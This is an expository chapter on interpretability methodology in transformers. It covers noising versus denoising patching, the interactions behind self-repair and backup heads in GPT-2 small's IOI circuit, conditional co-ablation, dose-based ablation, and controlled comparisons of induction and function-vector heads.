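*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that a component's effects in the two directions differ by an interaction between the component and everything that bypasses it, so a component that matters in one direction may not matter in the other. Every component in a transformer has a bypass, because the residual stream carries information from earlier layers around it. For an attention head, the bypass also includes the other heads in its layer.

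Let Y(b, m) be the output when the bypass is in state b and the component is in state m, where each can be clean or corrupted. Then

noising effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted)

denoising effect = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

Subtracting the second from the first gives

interaction = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted) − Y(corrupted, clean) + Y(corrupted, corrupted)

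so the noising effect is the denoising effect plus the interaction. In causal inference, the noising effect is called the natural indirect effect and the denoising effect the pure indirect effect. Denoising is "pure" in the sense that the bypass stays corrupted in both runs, so the whole change in output has to travel through the restored component.

Here is the calculation for two invented heads, with logit differences as outputs:

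| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Clean run, head corrupted | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Corrupted run, head restored | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Corrupted run | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Noising effect | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Denoising effect | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Interaction | −1.1 | +1.1 |

Restoring head A in a corrupted run (denoising) recovers much of the lost performance, but corrupting it in a clean run (noising) does little damage because the rest of the network compensates for most of the loss. Restoring head B recovers almost no performance, although corrupting it does considerable damage. Denoising therefore ranks A above B, while noising reverses the order.

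If we treat the component and its bypass as two players, as in the previous section, the denoising effect is the component's gain when it joins first and the noising effect is its gain when it joins last, so neither ranking is the true one. The interaction is the pair's dividend, and each component's Shapley value is the average of its two effects, 0.95 for A and 0.65 for B. Noising seems better for a question about the intact network, since everything else starts in its normal state.

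### How far the two rankings differ

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for every attention head in several models and compared the rankings. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. On the IOI task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three different, newly chosen names. With the new names, the correlation in GPT-2 medium was 0.15. For a task that asks for a year later than the one in the prompt, the correlation was 0.513 in GPT-2 small and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL.

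The results for single heads, averaged over 1,000 IOI prompt pairs in GPT-2 small, show how large the disagreement can be. The corrupted prompts use the new names. The number in brackets is the head's rank among all 144 heads.

| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1st) | 0.294 (12th) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2nd) | −0.473 (142nd) | −1.558 |
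| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133rd) | 1.214 (1st) | +1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19th) | 1.082 (2nd) | +1.062 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144th) | −1.249 (144th) | +0.365 |

Head 9.6 is the second most helpful head by denoising but the third most harmful by noising, so a study that used only one of these methods would have judged the head helpful or harmful depending on which it chose.

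The choice of corrupted prompt probably explains much of this pattern. All its names are new, so "Mary" doesn't appear in it. Pasting in a name mover's clean output supplies "Mary" directly, which has a large effect. Restoring head 8.6, which normally helps to steer the name movers towards "Mary", does nothing because the prompt contains no "Mary". Induction head 5.5 helps to detect the repeated name, and its signal is equally useless when the other heads are processing a sentence without a repeated name.

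Calling denoising a test of sufficiency can mislead, because the pasted output of head 9.9 already contains the results of all the earlier heads that influenced it in the clean run. In Aghilar and colleagues' test, the head had to compute its own output with nine others ablated, and restoring it gave no improvement. So the finished output of head 9.9 is enough to produce much of the behaviour, but the head can't produce that output by itself.

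Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should treat the interaction as a diagnostic instead of trying to eliminate it. A negative value usually marks the name movers and the backups that resemble them, and a positive value marks heads that work only in the right context. But head 10.7 also has a positive interaction, because it pushes towards the wrong name and does somewhat less harm when the rest of the network is clean. The sign alone therefore doesn't identify a head's role. It also doesn't show which other component is involved, so researchers have to remove components together to find out.

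### Close prompt pairs and compiled models

Similar prompts produce small interactions, as in a case where the output is the component's value times the bypass's value and both are 1 in the clean run. If both are 0 in the corrupted run, the noising effect is 1, the denoising effect is 0 and the interaction is 1. If both fall only to 0.9, the noising effect is 0.10, the denoising effect is 0.09 and the interaction is 0.01. Making the changes in the two values ten times smaller therefore makes the interaction a hundred times smaller.

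The general result is a bound:

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · (maximum curvature)

Here δ_M and δ_B are the changes in the component's output and in the bypass between the two prompts. The curvature measures how far the later layers depart from linearity over the range these changes span. When the prompts are similar, both changes are small. If the later layers are linear over that range, the interaction is zero however different the prompts are. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also moved six heads gradually from their clean to their corrupted values, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

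Similar wording is only a rough guide, though. They use the bound to explain why Vig and colleagues found in 2020 that noising and denoising nearly agreed on gender-bias prompts in which a single pronoun changed. But their own rank correlation for a gender-bias task is just 0.603.

Close prompt pairs can also hide part of the mechanism. If the corrupted IOI prompt swaps the two names, it still contains a repeated name, so the heads that detect repetition behave more similarly on the two prompts. With these pairs, none of the four induction heads ranks in the top 26 under noising, although one of them, head 5.5, ranks second with more distant pairs. Researchers who choose close pairs to make the two directions agree may therefore study a narrower mechanism than they intended.

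Compiled toy models mostly lack the interaction because Tracr stores each variable of a program in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Changing a component then affects only the operations that use its output. An interaction can arise only if one of those operations also reads another variable that differs between the prompts, as when it compares two counts.

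Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 Tracr programs and found no interaction above 0.00001 in 99 of them. These programs are popular benchmarks because the right circuit is known in advance. But ranking their components correctly barely tests whether a method can handle the interactions that make noising and denoising give different results in a trained network.

### What to choose and report

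The replacement value should depend on the question. Zeros are suitable for studying what happens when a component is switched off completely, while counterfactual values are suitable for studying one particular piece of information. When ranking components, it makes sense to repeat the removals with a second replacement, because a ranking that holds under both is much less likely to come from spoofing. This matters most in circuit tests that replace nearly the whole network.

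Studies also need to state the direction of patching, because "patching a head" can mean copying its clean activation into the corrupted run or its corrupted activation into the clean run. Testing both directions takes four outputs per component, two of which (the unpatched clean and corrupted runs) are the same for every component. Most studies have enough compute for this, and the same four outputs also give the interaction between the component and the rest of the network.

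Readers need to know how the researchers built the prompt pairs, since the difference between the prompts largely defines the task. They also need to know the spread of the effect, not only its average. For 22 of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit, the standard deviation of the denoising effect was larger than the average effect. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found similarly strong variation between inputs and showed that small changes to the data can produce very different circuits. With 1,000 pairs, the confidence interval around the mean can be narrow even if the mean describes few individual prompts well.

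A circuit's score depends partly on how researchers average the output metric across prompts. Suppose the intact network has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit alone has 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the network's gives 100%. Averaging the percentages for each prompt, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that the second method also gave substantially higher scores for the real IOI circuit.

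Researchers should also decide whether harmful components count as important. Mueller and colleagues use two scores for this reason. One is higher when a circuit performs well, so leaving out a harmful head can raise it. The other is higher when a circuit closely matches the whole network, including its mistakes, so a harmful head belongs in the circuit.

A usable report of removing one component can be short. For head 9.9, it could read: "In clean IOI runs, we replaced the head's output with its output on a paired prompt containing three different names. Over 1,000 pairs, the logit difference fell by 0.29 on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.26 to 0.33."

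## Removing a component together with its possible backups

Restoring head 9.9 in a corrupted run had a much larger effect than corrupting it in a clean run. One likely reason is self-repair, in which later components change their contributions after a removal and preserve part of the behaviour. To find out what such a head normally does, researchers have to remove it together with any components that might be replacing it.

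### The name movers and their backups

In the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues set the outputs of the three name movers to zero, then those of the eight heads that Wang and colleagues had listed as backups, then all eleven. On their prompts, the intact network's margin in favour of the right name was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of single drops | Joint drop |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
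| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the drops from removing each one alone, whereas for random sets of the same size the joint effect was roughly the sum of the individual effects. If we treat the name movers and the backups as two mechanisms, the damage from removing both exceeds the sum of their separate effects by 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. Each group can compensate for much of the loss of the other. About half of the margin remains after removing all eleven heads, so other components also contribute to it.

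Gong and colleagues also measured each head's direct contribution, which is how far its output moves the final margin without passing through later layers.

| Heads | Intact network | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |

The backups tripled their contribution, but the other 133 heads compensated for slightly more of the loss than the backups did. On balance, those heads pushed the model away from the right name before the removal and slightly towards it afterwards. A study that looked only for backups would therefore miss about half of the compensation.

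Wang and colleagues identified the backups in 2022 by knocking out the name movers and looking at how other heads' direct effects changed. McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, described compensation between whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind language model. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, attributed part of self-repair to layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream. Removing a large output shrinks the stream, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. They attributed another part to a small number of neurons that normally oppose an earlier head and stop doing so when it is gone. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and probably has no single mechanism. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, call Rushing and Nanda's study the most systematic to date.

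### Conditional co-ablation

Finding the backups in GPT-2 small took a good deal of prior knowledge about the circuit. Gong and colleagues propose a more general procedure, conditional co-ablation, for a researcher who already has a primary set, meaning the components whose backups they want to find. It works as follows:

1. Run the intact network and record its logits.
2. Remove one candidate, record how the logits change, and repeat this for every candidate.
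3. Remove the whole primary set at once and record the new logits.
4. With the primary set still missing, remove each candidate in turn and record how the logits change from their values in step 3.
5. Rank the candidates by how much larger their effect is in step 4 than in step 2.

In symbols, the score for a candidate u and a primary set S is

growth(u) = E(z_S − z_{S+u}) − E(z_0 − z_u)

where z_0 stands for the intact network's logits and the other subscripts list what is missing. E turns a change in the logits into a single number. It is the variance of the change across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact network's probabilities and averaged over prompts. Changes to likely tokens therefore count more, and raising every logit by the same amount counts for nothing, since that leaves the probabilities as they were.

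A head can have a large effect after the name movers are removed simply because it already had one. Subtracting the earlier effect gives such a head a score near zero, while a backup, which has little effect at first and a larger one later, gets a high score. The change in a candidate's effect on the logits also combines all its interactions with the primary set, in the sense of the Möbius decomposition, so researchers don't have to measure each interaction separately.

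Gong and colleagues prove that step 2 can't do the job alone. Suppose the output is

output = q + (1 − q) · b

where q is 1 if the primary set is present and 0 if it is missing, and b is the activation of a backup. A second component, n, has no connection to the output at all. On the intact network, b and n both have an activation of 1. Removing b leaves the output at 1, because q = 1 cancels the term that contains b, and removing n changes nothing either. The output's derivative is zero for both. A score calculated from a component's own activation, derivative and single drop must therefore give the backup and the irrelevant component the same value. Once the primary set is missing, removing b lowers the output from 1 to 0, while removing n still has no effect.

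The proof covers only scores built from those three quantities, and it assumes a perfectly dormant backup. Gong and colleagues also ranked heads by how closely the size of their output rises and falls with that of the name movers in the intact network. The proof does not cover this method, because the method compares each candidate with the primary set. It requires no removal and finds the backups almost as well as conditional co-ablation does.

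### How well it finds the backups

The table compares several rankings of the 141 heads other than the name movers. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so guessing would score 0.5. The number of runs excludes the run of the intact network.

| Ranking by | Runs of the network | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Single drop in the intact network | 141 | 0.603 |
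| AtP*, a gradient-based estimate of removal effects | 24, half of them backward | 0.665 |
| Effect once the name movers are gone | 142 | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect (conditional co-ablation) | 283 | 0.941 |

AtP* is the strongest of the standard attribution scores that Gong and colleagues computed on the intact network. Ranking heads by how strongly they attend to the right name does much better, at 0.96. It also needs no removal, but it only works if one already knows what a name mover does. Part of the gap between single drops and growth comes from using zeros as replacements. With mean ablation, single drops reach 0.753 and growth reaches 0.974, so growth's advantage is smaller but still large.

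Although the ROC-AUC is high, only four of the eight top-ranked heads are among the eight backups listed by Wang and colleagues, and six of those backups appear in the top 20. Dividing the two effects instead of subtracting them puts all eight backups in the top 20, but Gong and colleagues prefer subtraction because division becomes unstable when a head's intact effect is close to zero.

This test could be circular, because Wang and colleagues found the backups through their response to the loss of the name movers, and conditional co-ablation looks for a similar response. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list from the intact network alone. It contains heads that attend to the right name and can copy it, but contribute little to the answer. Three of its five heads are also on the original list. Growth scored 0.983 on the new list and single drops scored 0.444, which largely answers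 the objection.

Gong and colleagues also tested whether the method picks out heads that react to any kind of damage. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in damage to the margin and in overall change to the output. With these as the primary set, the ROC-AUC fell to about 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the network is disturbed. Layer normalisation doesn't explain the result either. When they fixed the rescaling factors at their intact values, the backups kept about 81% of their growth, and the ROC-AUC rose to 0.983.

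### Do the heads it finds carry the repair?

Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the top eight heads at the outputs they had in the intact network. The frozen heads still made their normal contribution, but they couldn't change it in response to the removal. If such changes were part of the repair, the margin should fall further than it did without the freezing.

Freezing the heads that conditional co-ablation selects lowered the margin by another 0.90. Freezing the eight known backups lowered it by 0.57, and freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, with a wide spread. So the selected heads do some of the repair, but the test isn't specific to backups. Freezing the top eight heads from AtP*, none of which is a known backup, lowered the margin by 1.36. Freezing the heads whose direct contribution rose most lowered it by 1.62, and that set repeatedly included head 10.7,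 the negative name mover. Freezing a head that normally opposes the right name also lowers the margin, because the head keeps opposing that name.

Gong and colleagues also tested whether the selected heads complete the circuit. They kept only the heads in a circuit, replaced all others with their mean outputs, and measured how far the margin fell when they also removed the name movers. They compared this drop with the drop in the full network and called the difference incompleteness. Incompleteness was 0.47 for the circuit without backups, 0.30 for the circuit as Wang and colleagues described it, and 0.24 after adding the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation. Adding random heads gave 0.50.

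The lowest incompleteness, 0.18, came from ranking heads by their effect after the name movers were removed, but only one of the eight heads selected this way is a known backup. A set can therefore have low incompleteness without containing the right heads. For this reason, Gong and colleagues also removed each selected set along with the name movers and compared the result with that of removing the known backups instead. The margins differed by an average of 0.99 for their method, 1.71 for the set with the lowest incompleteness and 1.24 for random sets. Their method came closest, but an average error of 0.99 is large relative to the total joint drop of 1.30.

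The evidence from other tasks and networks is weaker. Across twelve further tests in GPT-2 small, a head's growth had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with the amount of repair it carried, although the two correlated in eleven of the tests. Gong and colleagues also removed four induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, from each of eight other models, along with ten heads chosen by each method. In all eight models, the heads chosen by growth caused more extra damage than random heads. On average they caused 6.7 times as much, while heads chosen by AtP*, which needs no removal, caused 6.9 times as much, though one model contributes heavily to both averages. Growth has so far shown a clear advantage over AtP* only on the IOI circuit, which is also the only one of these cases with a known list of backups.

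### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the components that seem to repair a behaviour were already opposing the removed signal in the intact network. Removing the signal ends that opposition, which looks like a repair. They therefore reject the idea, suggested by the word "backup", that such a component stays inactive until something fails.

Ahmad and colleagues studied how four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether a statement is true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They call these neurons the core.

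Instead of deleting the core, they varied the strength of its signal. Let a(x) be a core neuron's activation on one statement and a(x′) its activation on the partner. With m as the midpoint of the two values and Δ = a(x′) − a(x), the dose λ sets the activation to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2) · Δ

At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its normal activation. At λ = 0 it sits at the midpoint and carries no information about which statement is true. At λ = −1 it has the partner's activation.

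Solving for λ gives the dose that any replacement value v amounts to:

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner. Replacing it with the mean, 7, is a dose of 0. Replacing it with 0 is a dose of about −2.3 on the true statement, well past a full reversal of the signal (−1). On the false statement, replacing it with 0 is a dose of about +2.3, which makes the signal for "false" stronger than normal. Zeroing this neuron on both prompts and averaging the drops would therefore mix two opposite interventions.

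Mean ablation has this problem too. Ahmad and colleagues calculated the doses for IOI in GPT-2 small and found that replacing the name movers with their means gave a dose of about 0 for the typical prompt pair. But for head 9.6, 40% of pairs received a dose outside the range from −1 to 1, compared with 8% for head 9.9.

### The linear law

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much later components contribute to the verdict at each dose. They held the core at the dose, gave a later component the activation it would have on the partner statement, and recorded how much of the correct verdict's margin disappeared. A positive contribution means that the component supports the correct verdict, and a negative one means that it opposes it. Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, they describe the contribution of a component r as a straight line:

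E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r · λ

Here own_r is what the component contributes when the core carries no signal, and γ_r is the slope. A component is called a counterweight if its slope is negative and a relay if its slope is positive.

For one neuron in layer 31 of the Mistral model, for example, the fitted intercept and slope on true statements are both about −0.40. The line therefore gives −0.80 in the intact network, −0.40 with the core's signal removed and roughly 0 with the signal reversed. The measured values were −0.77 in the intact network and +0.02 with the signal reversed. The neuron hinders less from the smallest dose onward, until its effect is close to zero, but it never starts to help.

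Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero (52 counterweights and 16 relays). Ahmad and colleagues describe these 68 as following the law, but a nonzero slope doesn't show that the response is straight. The evidence for straightness comes from doses they left out of the fit, where the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model. A curve through the same fitted points predicted those doses' responses better, with about a sixth of the squared error, so the response bends a little. Beyond a full reversal it levels off, and the line no longer applies.

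The proportion of counterweights may also not be typical of language models. Ahmad and colleagues picked components whose outputs promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, and a different selection could have given a different mix.

In models with two core neurons, Ahmad and colleagues compared the effect of dosing one with that of dosing both. If the neurons affected the later components independently, their separate effects would add up exactly to the joint effect. In the Mistral model, dosing both neurons at low doses moved the opposing components by more than the sum of the separate effects. Ahmad and colleagues explain that when only one neuron is dosed, the other still carries some of the signal and keeps the opposing components working. In the Gemma model, the joint effect was slightly less than the sum. At a full reversal, the average response was 0.43 for both neurons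 together, against 0.34 and 0.13 separately. Dosing both neurons always had a larger effect than dosing one.

The main limitation is that almost all of this evidence comes from one task, measured at a single token. Ahmad and colleagues' only other test was on the IOI circuit, where they dosed name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and looked at the ten circuit heads in later layers. Seven of the ten followed the law, this time with a check for linearity, and all seven had negative slopes. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13.

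### Telling recruitment from release

Researchers can't settle this dispute with joint removals if they report only the joint excess. Consider two toy networks that each output 2 when intact and 0 when both parts are missing. In the first, the primary part supplies 2, and a backup supplies 1 if the primary part is missing. In the second, the primary part supplies 3, and an opponent subtracts a third of whatever the primary part supplies.

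| Second part | Drop without the primary part | Drop without the second part | Joint drop | Joint excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 1 | 0 | 2 | +1 |
| Opponent | 2 | −1 | 2 | +1 |

In both networks, removing the primary part lowers the output by 1 less than that part supplies, and the joint excess is +1. Removing only the second part distinguishes the networks, because the output stays the same if that part is a dormant backup and improves if it is an opponent. If the primary part has already been removed, removing the backup worsens the output, while removing the opponent has no effect.

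By this test, GPT-2 small seems to contain both. Removing the eight backups from the intact network lowered the margin by 0.30, so as a group they support the right name from the start. Head 10.7 is an opponent, because corrupting it in a clean run raised the logit difference by 1.25. It also has the steepest slope in Ahmad and colleagues' test, which fits the idea of release well.

Their evidence is less convincing for the backups. A negative slope means that a component's contribution rises as the name movers weaken, whether that contribution starts out negative or positive. A head that adds 0.05 in the intact network and 0.15 after a full reversal has a negative slope, so it counts as a counterweight, although it never opposes the right name and most people would call it a backup. Showing that a backup is really a released opponent would require a negative contribution in the intact network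 as well as a negative slope.

A second test is to weaken the main component gradually. A component that switches on only after a failure should not respond to slight weakening but should respond later, whereas one with a standing connection should respond from the first small change. Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in steps of 25%. The average drop from removing one backup was 0.047 with the name movers intact, then 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104 with them fully removed. This increase is almost exactly linear, which is evidence against a switch. It isn't conclusive, since eight heads that switched on at different points could also produce a linear average. Measuring each head separately would give much better evidence.

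Head 10.6 would be a good place to start because two studies disagree about it. Gong and colleagues describe it as a typical dormant backup whose direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when all three name movers are removed. Ahmad and colleagues found a slope of −0.012 for it, too small to distinguish from zero. They left the third name mover in place, swapped activations instead of zeroing them, and measured total rather than direct effects. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

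My best guess is that release explains the change in the negative heads and that the backups are ordinary helpers that respond gradually. If so, Ahmad and colleagues are right that nothing needs to switch on, but "opposition" is the wrong word for much of what they measured in this circuit.

The choice of metric can hide the difference between a backup and an opponent. In the entity-binding network, blocking only the token after the query lowered accuracy by one point, as removing a backup might. But accuracy started at 98%, so removing an opponent could have raised it by at most two points. Logits have no such ceiling, so they would give a fairer test.

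### Interactions in larger sets

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a general result about removing several components at once. For a set C, with corrupted values as the replacements,

joint drop of C = sum of the single drops + sum of the interactions of every group of two or more components in C

Two components have one interaction, the joint excess. Three components have three pair interactions and one triple interaction. The eleven name movers and backups form 2,036 groups of two or more, each with its own interaction. Removing all eleven together causes a drop of 1.30, while the drops from removing each one alone add up to 0.67. The difference of 0.63 is the sum of all 2,036 interactions, so it doesn't show which groups are responsible.

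These interactions are separate from the one between a single component and its bypass, which makes noising and denoising disagree. Each single drop in the formula already includes an interaction of that kind, so measuring every head by both noising and denoising still doesn't predict the effect of removing several heads together. According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, a negative interaction with the bypass also explains why the backup name movers have such small single drops.

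In their most surprising example, they replaced the outputs of all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small with those from a prompt containing other names, which reduced the logit difference by 3.68. Replacing only the 26 heads in the IOI circuit reduced it by more. Replacing the other 118 heads as well must have offset some of that reduction, perhaps because a few of them push the output towards the wrong name once the circuit is disabled.

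Removing more components therefore doesn't necessarily cause a larger drop in performance. In the usual test of a circuit, helpful and harmful interactions among the replaced components can cancel, so a small drop is only weak evidence that the circuit is complete.

### Choosing which pairs to remove

The three mechanisms in the binding formula form three pairs, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues could test them all. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and current models have many more heads. Researchers therefore usually need a way to narrow the search.

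A sensible starting point is a component that seems to contribute a lot but whose removal alone lowers the margin only slightly. The name movers contribute 2.52 to the margin directly, but removing them lowers it by only 0.28. A gap this large suggests that something is compensating, so the name movers can serve as the primary set in a search for backups. Components with a small direct contribution and a small drop when removed alone are less promising, although one of them could still be a backup for something else.

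Conditional co-ablation can work with an incomplete primary set. Its ROC-AUC was still 0.94 with just one of the three name movers, and 0.97 with two. Adding heads from outside the circuit did more harm than leaving out name movers. With all three name movers in the set, adding one outside head lowered the score to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. Leaving a head out is probably better when it isn't clear whether it belongs in the primary set.

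The next step is to measure how every other component's effect changes once the primary set is removed, which took 283 runs in GPT-2 small. Gong and colleagues also paired each candidate with each name mover separately and added up the interactions. This took 567 runs and scored 0.927, almost as high as removing all three name movers together. In this circuit, removing pairs gives most of the information needed to find the backups, but removing the primary set as a group works slightly better and takes about half as many runs.

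For larger networks, other methods can produce a shortlist with less compute. Subtracting AtP* estimates made before the removal from those made after it gave a ROC-AUC of 0.938 with far fewer runs. Ranking heads by how closely their activity follows that of the name movers gave 0.93. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction in which a core neuron writes to the residual stream with the directions from which later components read. This comparison requires only the network's weights, and its results correlated with the size of the slopes at 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. It can suggest which components are strongly connected to the core, but it can't distinguish a counterweight from a relay.

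Researchers should look at both ends of the ranking that conditional co-ablation produces. Components whose effect grows when the primary set is removed rank at the top. A component that opposes the behaviour, and whose effect shrinks when the primary set is removed, gets a negative score and ranks near the bottom, even though it may account for just as much of the apparent repair. Such components are easy to find if researchers record whether each removal helps or hurts the behaviour, as well as how much it changes the output.

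Removing components in pairs can still miss ones that matter if they have several backups. Suppose any one of three heads is enough to produce the behaviour. Removing any two of them then has no effect, so a researcher who tests only pairs could conclude that the heads are irrelevant. Researchers can avoid this by removing the primary set and the whole shortlist of possible backups at once. If the behaviour collapses, they can put the candidates back one at a time to see which restores it.

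## Comparing two rival mechanisms with controls

Researchers often have two competing explanations of the same behaviour, each with its own group of components. They can remove each group and compare the damage, but removing a group can do a lot of damage simply because the group contains more components, because the network is fragile at that depth, or because the two groups share components.

### A minimum design

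To compare groups A and B fairly, researchers need to remove A, remove B, remove both, and remove random groups of the same size. They also need a second task that should depend on only one of the two mechanisms. Here is an invented example, with accuracy in percent:

| Heads removed | Main task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 90 |
| A (20 heads) | 50 | 88 |
| B (20 heads) | 73 | 60 |
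| A and B (40 heads) | 35 | 56 |
| 20 random heads | 74 | 86 |
| 40 random heads | 66 | 81 |

Removing B lowers accuracy on the main task by 7 points, and removing 20 random heads lowers it by 6, so B looks irrelevant to that task. On the second task, removing B lowers accuracy by 30 points and removing A lowers it by only 2, so the removal of B did work.

Removing both groups lowers the main-task score by 45 points, 8 more than the two single drops combined. But removing more heads can do disproportionately more damage, whichever heads they are. Removing 40 random heads lowers the score by 14 points, 2 more than twice the drop from removing 20. About 6 of the 8 extra points therefore seem specific to A and B, so B probably does contribute to the main task, mostly when A is missing.

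Random control heads should come from the same layers as the heads being tested, because ablating heads can do more damage at some depths than at others. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) zeroes the 2% of heads in each layer that copy most strongly and compares the damage with that from zeroing the same number of random heads in each layer. But taking a fixed share from every layer also selects weak heads in layers that have no strong ones. Researchers also need several random draws, since a single draw might happen to include an important head.

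### Induction heads against function-vector heads

In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, such as continuing "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:" with "Lima". One explanation is that induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Another is that function-vector (FV) heads carry a compact representation of the task itself, here "name the capital". Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

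Each attention head gets two scores, one for each mechanism. The induction score uses random sequences of 50 tokens that each occur twice. It measures how much a head, during the second occurrence, attends to the token that followed the current one in the first. The function vector (FV) score measures how much the probability of the right answer rises when a head's average output over normal prompts for a task is inserted into prompts with shuffled answers. The top 2% of heads on each score count as induction heads and FV heads, respectively.

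Few heads were both induction heads and function vector (FV) heads. Seven models had no overlap between the two groups, and the other five had between 5% and 15%. But in most models the FV heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and the induction heads ranked about as high for FV score.

Yin and Steinhardt then replaced between 1% and 20% of the heads with their mean outputs and measured accuracy on 19 tasks. Removing FV heads lowered accuracy the most, but removing induction heads also lowered it more than removing random heads. As more heads were removed, the effects of removing the two kinds converged. From these results alone, one could reasonably have concluded that both mechanisms drive in-context learning.

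The damage from removing induction heads may come from losing FV heads, since the two scores are correlated. If FV heads typically rank in the top 5% to 10% for induction, removing the top 10% of induction heads also removes many of the best FV heads. So Yin and Steinhardt repeated the removals with exclusion, skipping any induction head in the top 2% for FV and any FV head in the top 2% for induction. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as much damage as removing random heads, while removing FV heads still did a lot of damage. They concluded that FV heads are the main driver, and that the earlier effect of induction heads came mostly from heads that do both jobs.

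Exclusion protects only the top 2%, so a larger group of induction heads can still contain FV heads that rank just below the cutoff. But this overlap should make induction heads look more important than they are, so it doesn't weaken the finding that induction heads matter little.

I'm more concerned about how the study selected the heads. The FV score measures how much a head helps the network answer in-context tasks correctly, while the induction score measures only where a head attends. The FV group therefore consists of heads already known to affect this kind of behaviour. Yin and Steinhardt used different tasks for scoring and testing, which guards against overfitting but doesn't remove this advantage. A fairer comparison would use induction heads that also have a measured effect on some output.

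None of their conditions removes both groups together, so induction heads might help when the FV heads are missing. Researchers who add that condition should treat any shared heads as a third group. Suppose the heads found only in group A contribute 10 points, those found only in group B contribute 10, the shared heads contribute 20, and these effects add. Removing either group loses 30 points, and removing both loses 40. The joint excess is 40 − (30 + 30) = −20 points, which looks like mutual dependence even though the heads don't interact.

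The choice of measure explains much of the disagreement with earlier work. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed induction heads as the main mechanism, and measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. When Yin and Steinhardt used this measure in models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads lowered the score more than removing FV heads, though the gap narrowed in larger models. Model size also affected the results for few-shot accuracy, where removing either group had similar effects in the smallest model.

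A difference between two losses can be a misleading second measure, because it can improve when the network gets worse. In the 2022 study, removing most of the other heads seemed to increase in-context learning. The proposed explanation was that context can also help predict some tokens that the network normally predicts by other means, so the network relies more on context when a removal damages those means. For example, suppose the intact network has a loss of 3.0 on the 50th token and 2.5 on the 500th, a difference of 0.5. If a removal raises the losses to 3.6 and 2.9, the difference grows to 0.7 although both predictions are worse. Reporting the two losses separately avoids this confusion.

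### Single and double dissociation

In neuropsychology, a single dissociation occurs when damage to one region impairs task X but spares task Y. This could mean that the region is specialised for X, or that X is harder than Y and so is affected first by any loss of general capacity. A double dissociation adds a second region whose damage impairs Y but spares X. Difficulty can't easily explain both results, because X would have to be both harder and easier than Y.

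Mechanistic Validity's *The Neuroscience Lens*, a guide to testing claims about circuits, takes this logic from Tim Shallice's 1988 book on neuropsychology. It recommends removing several circuits one at a time, measuring performance on every task after each removal, and arranging the results in a grid of circuits against tasks. If the circuits are specialised, the large drops in performance are on the diagonal, which pairs each circuit with its own task. A circuit whose removal damages every task is probably a general bottleneck. According to the guide, interpretability researchers usually report only the diagonal.

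Yin and Steinhardt's results form a weak double dissociation. FV heads matter more for few-shot accuracy, and induction heads matter more for the difference in token loss. Each comparison uses a single measure, so accuracy and loss don't have to be converted to a common scale. The accuracy gap widens with model size while the loss gap narrows, so the pattern is probably clearest in mid-sized models.

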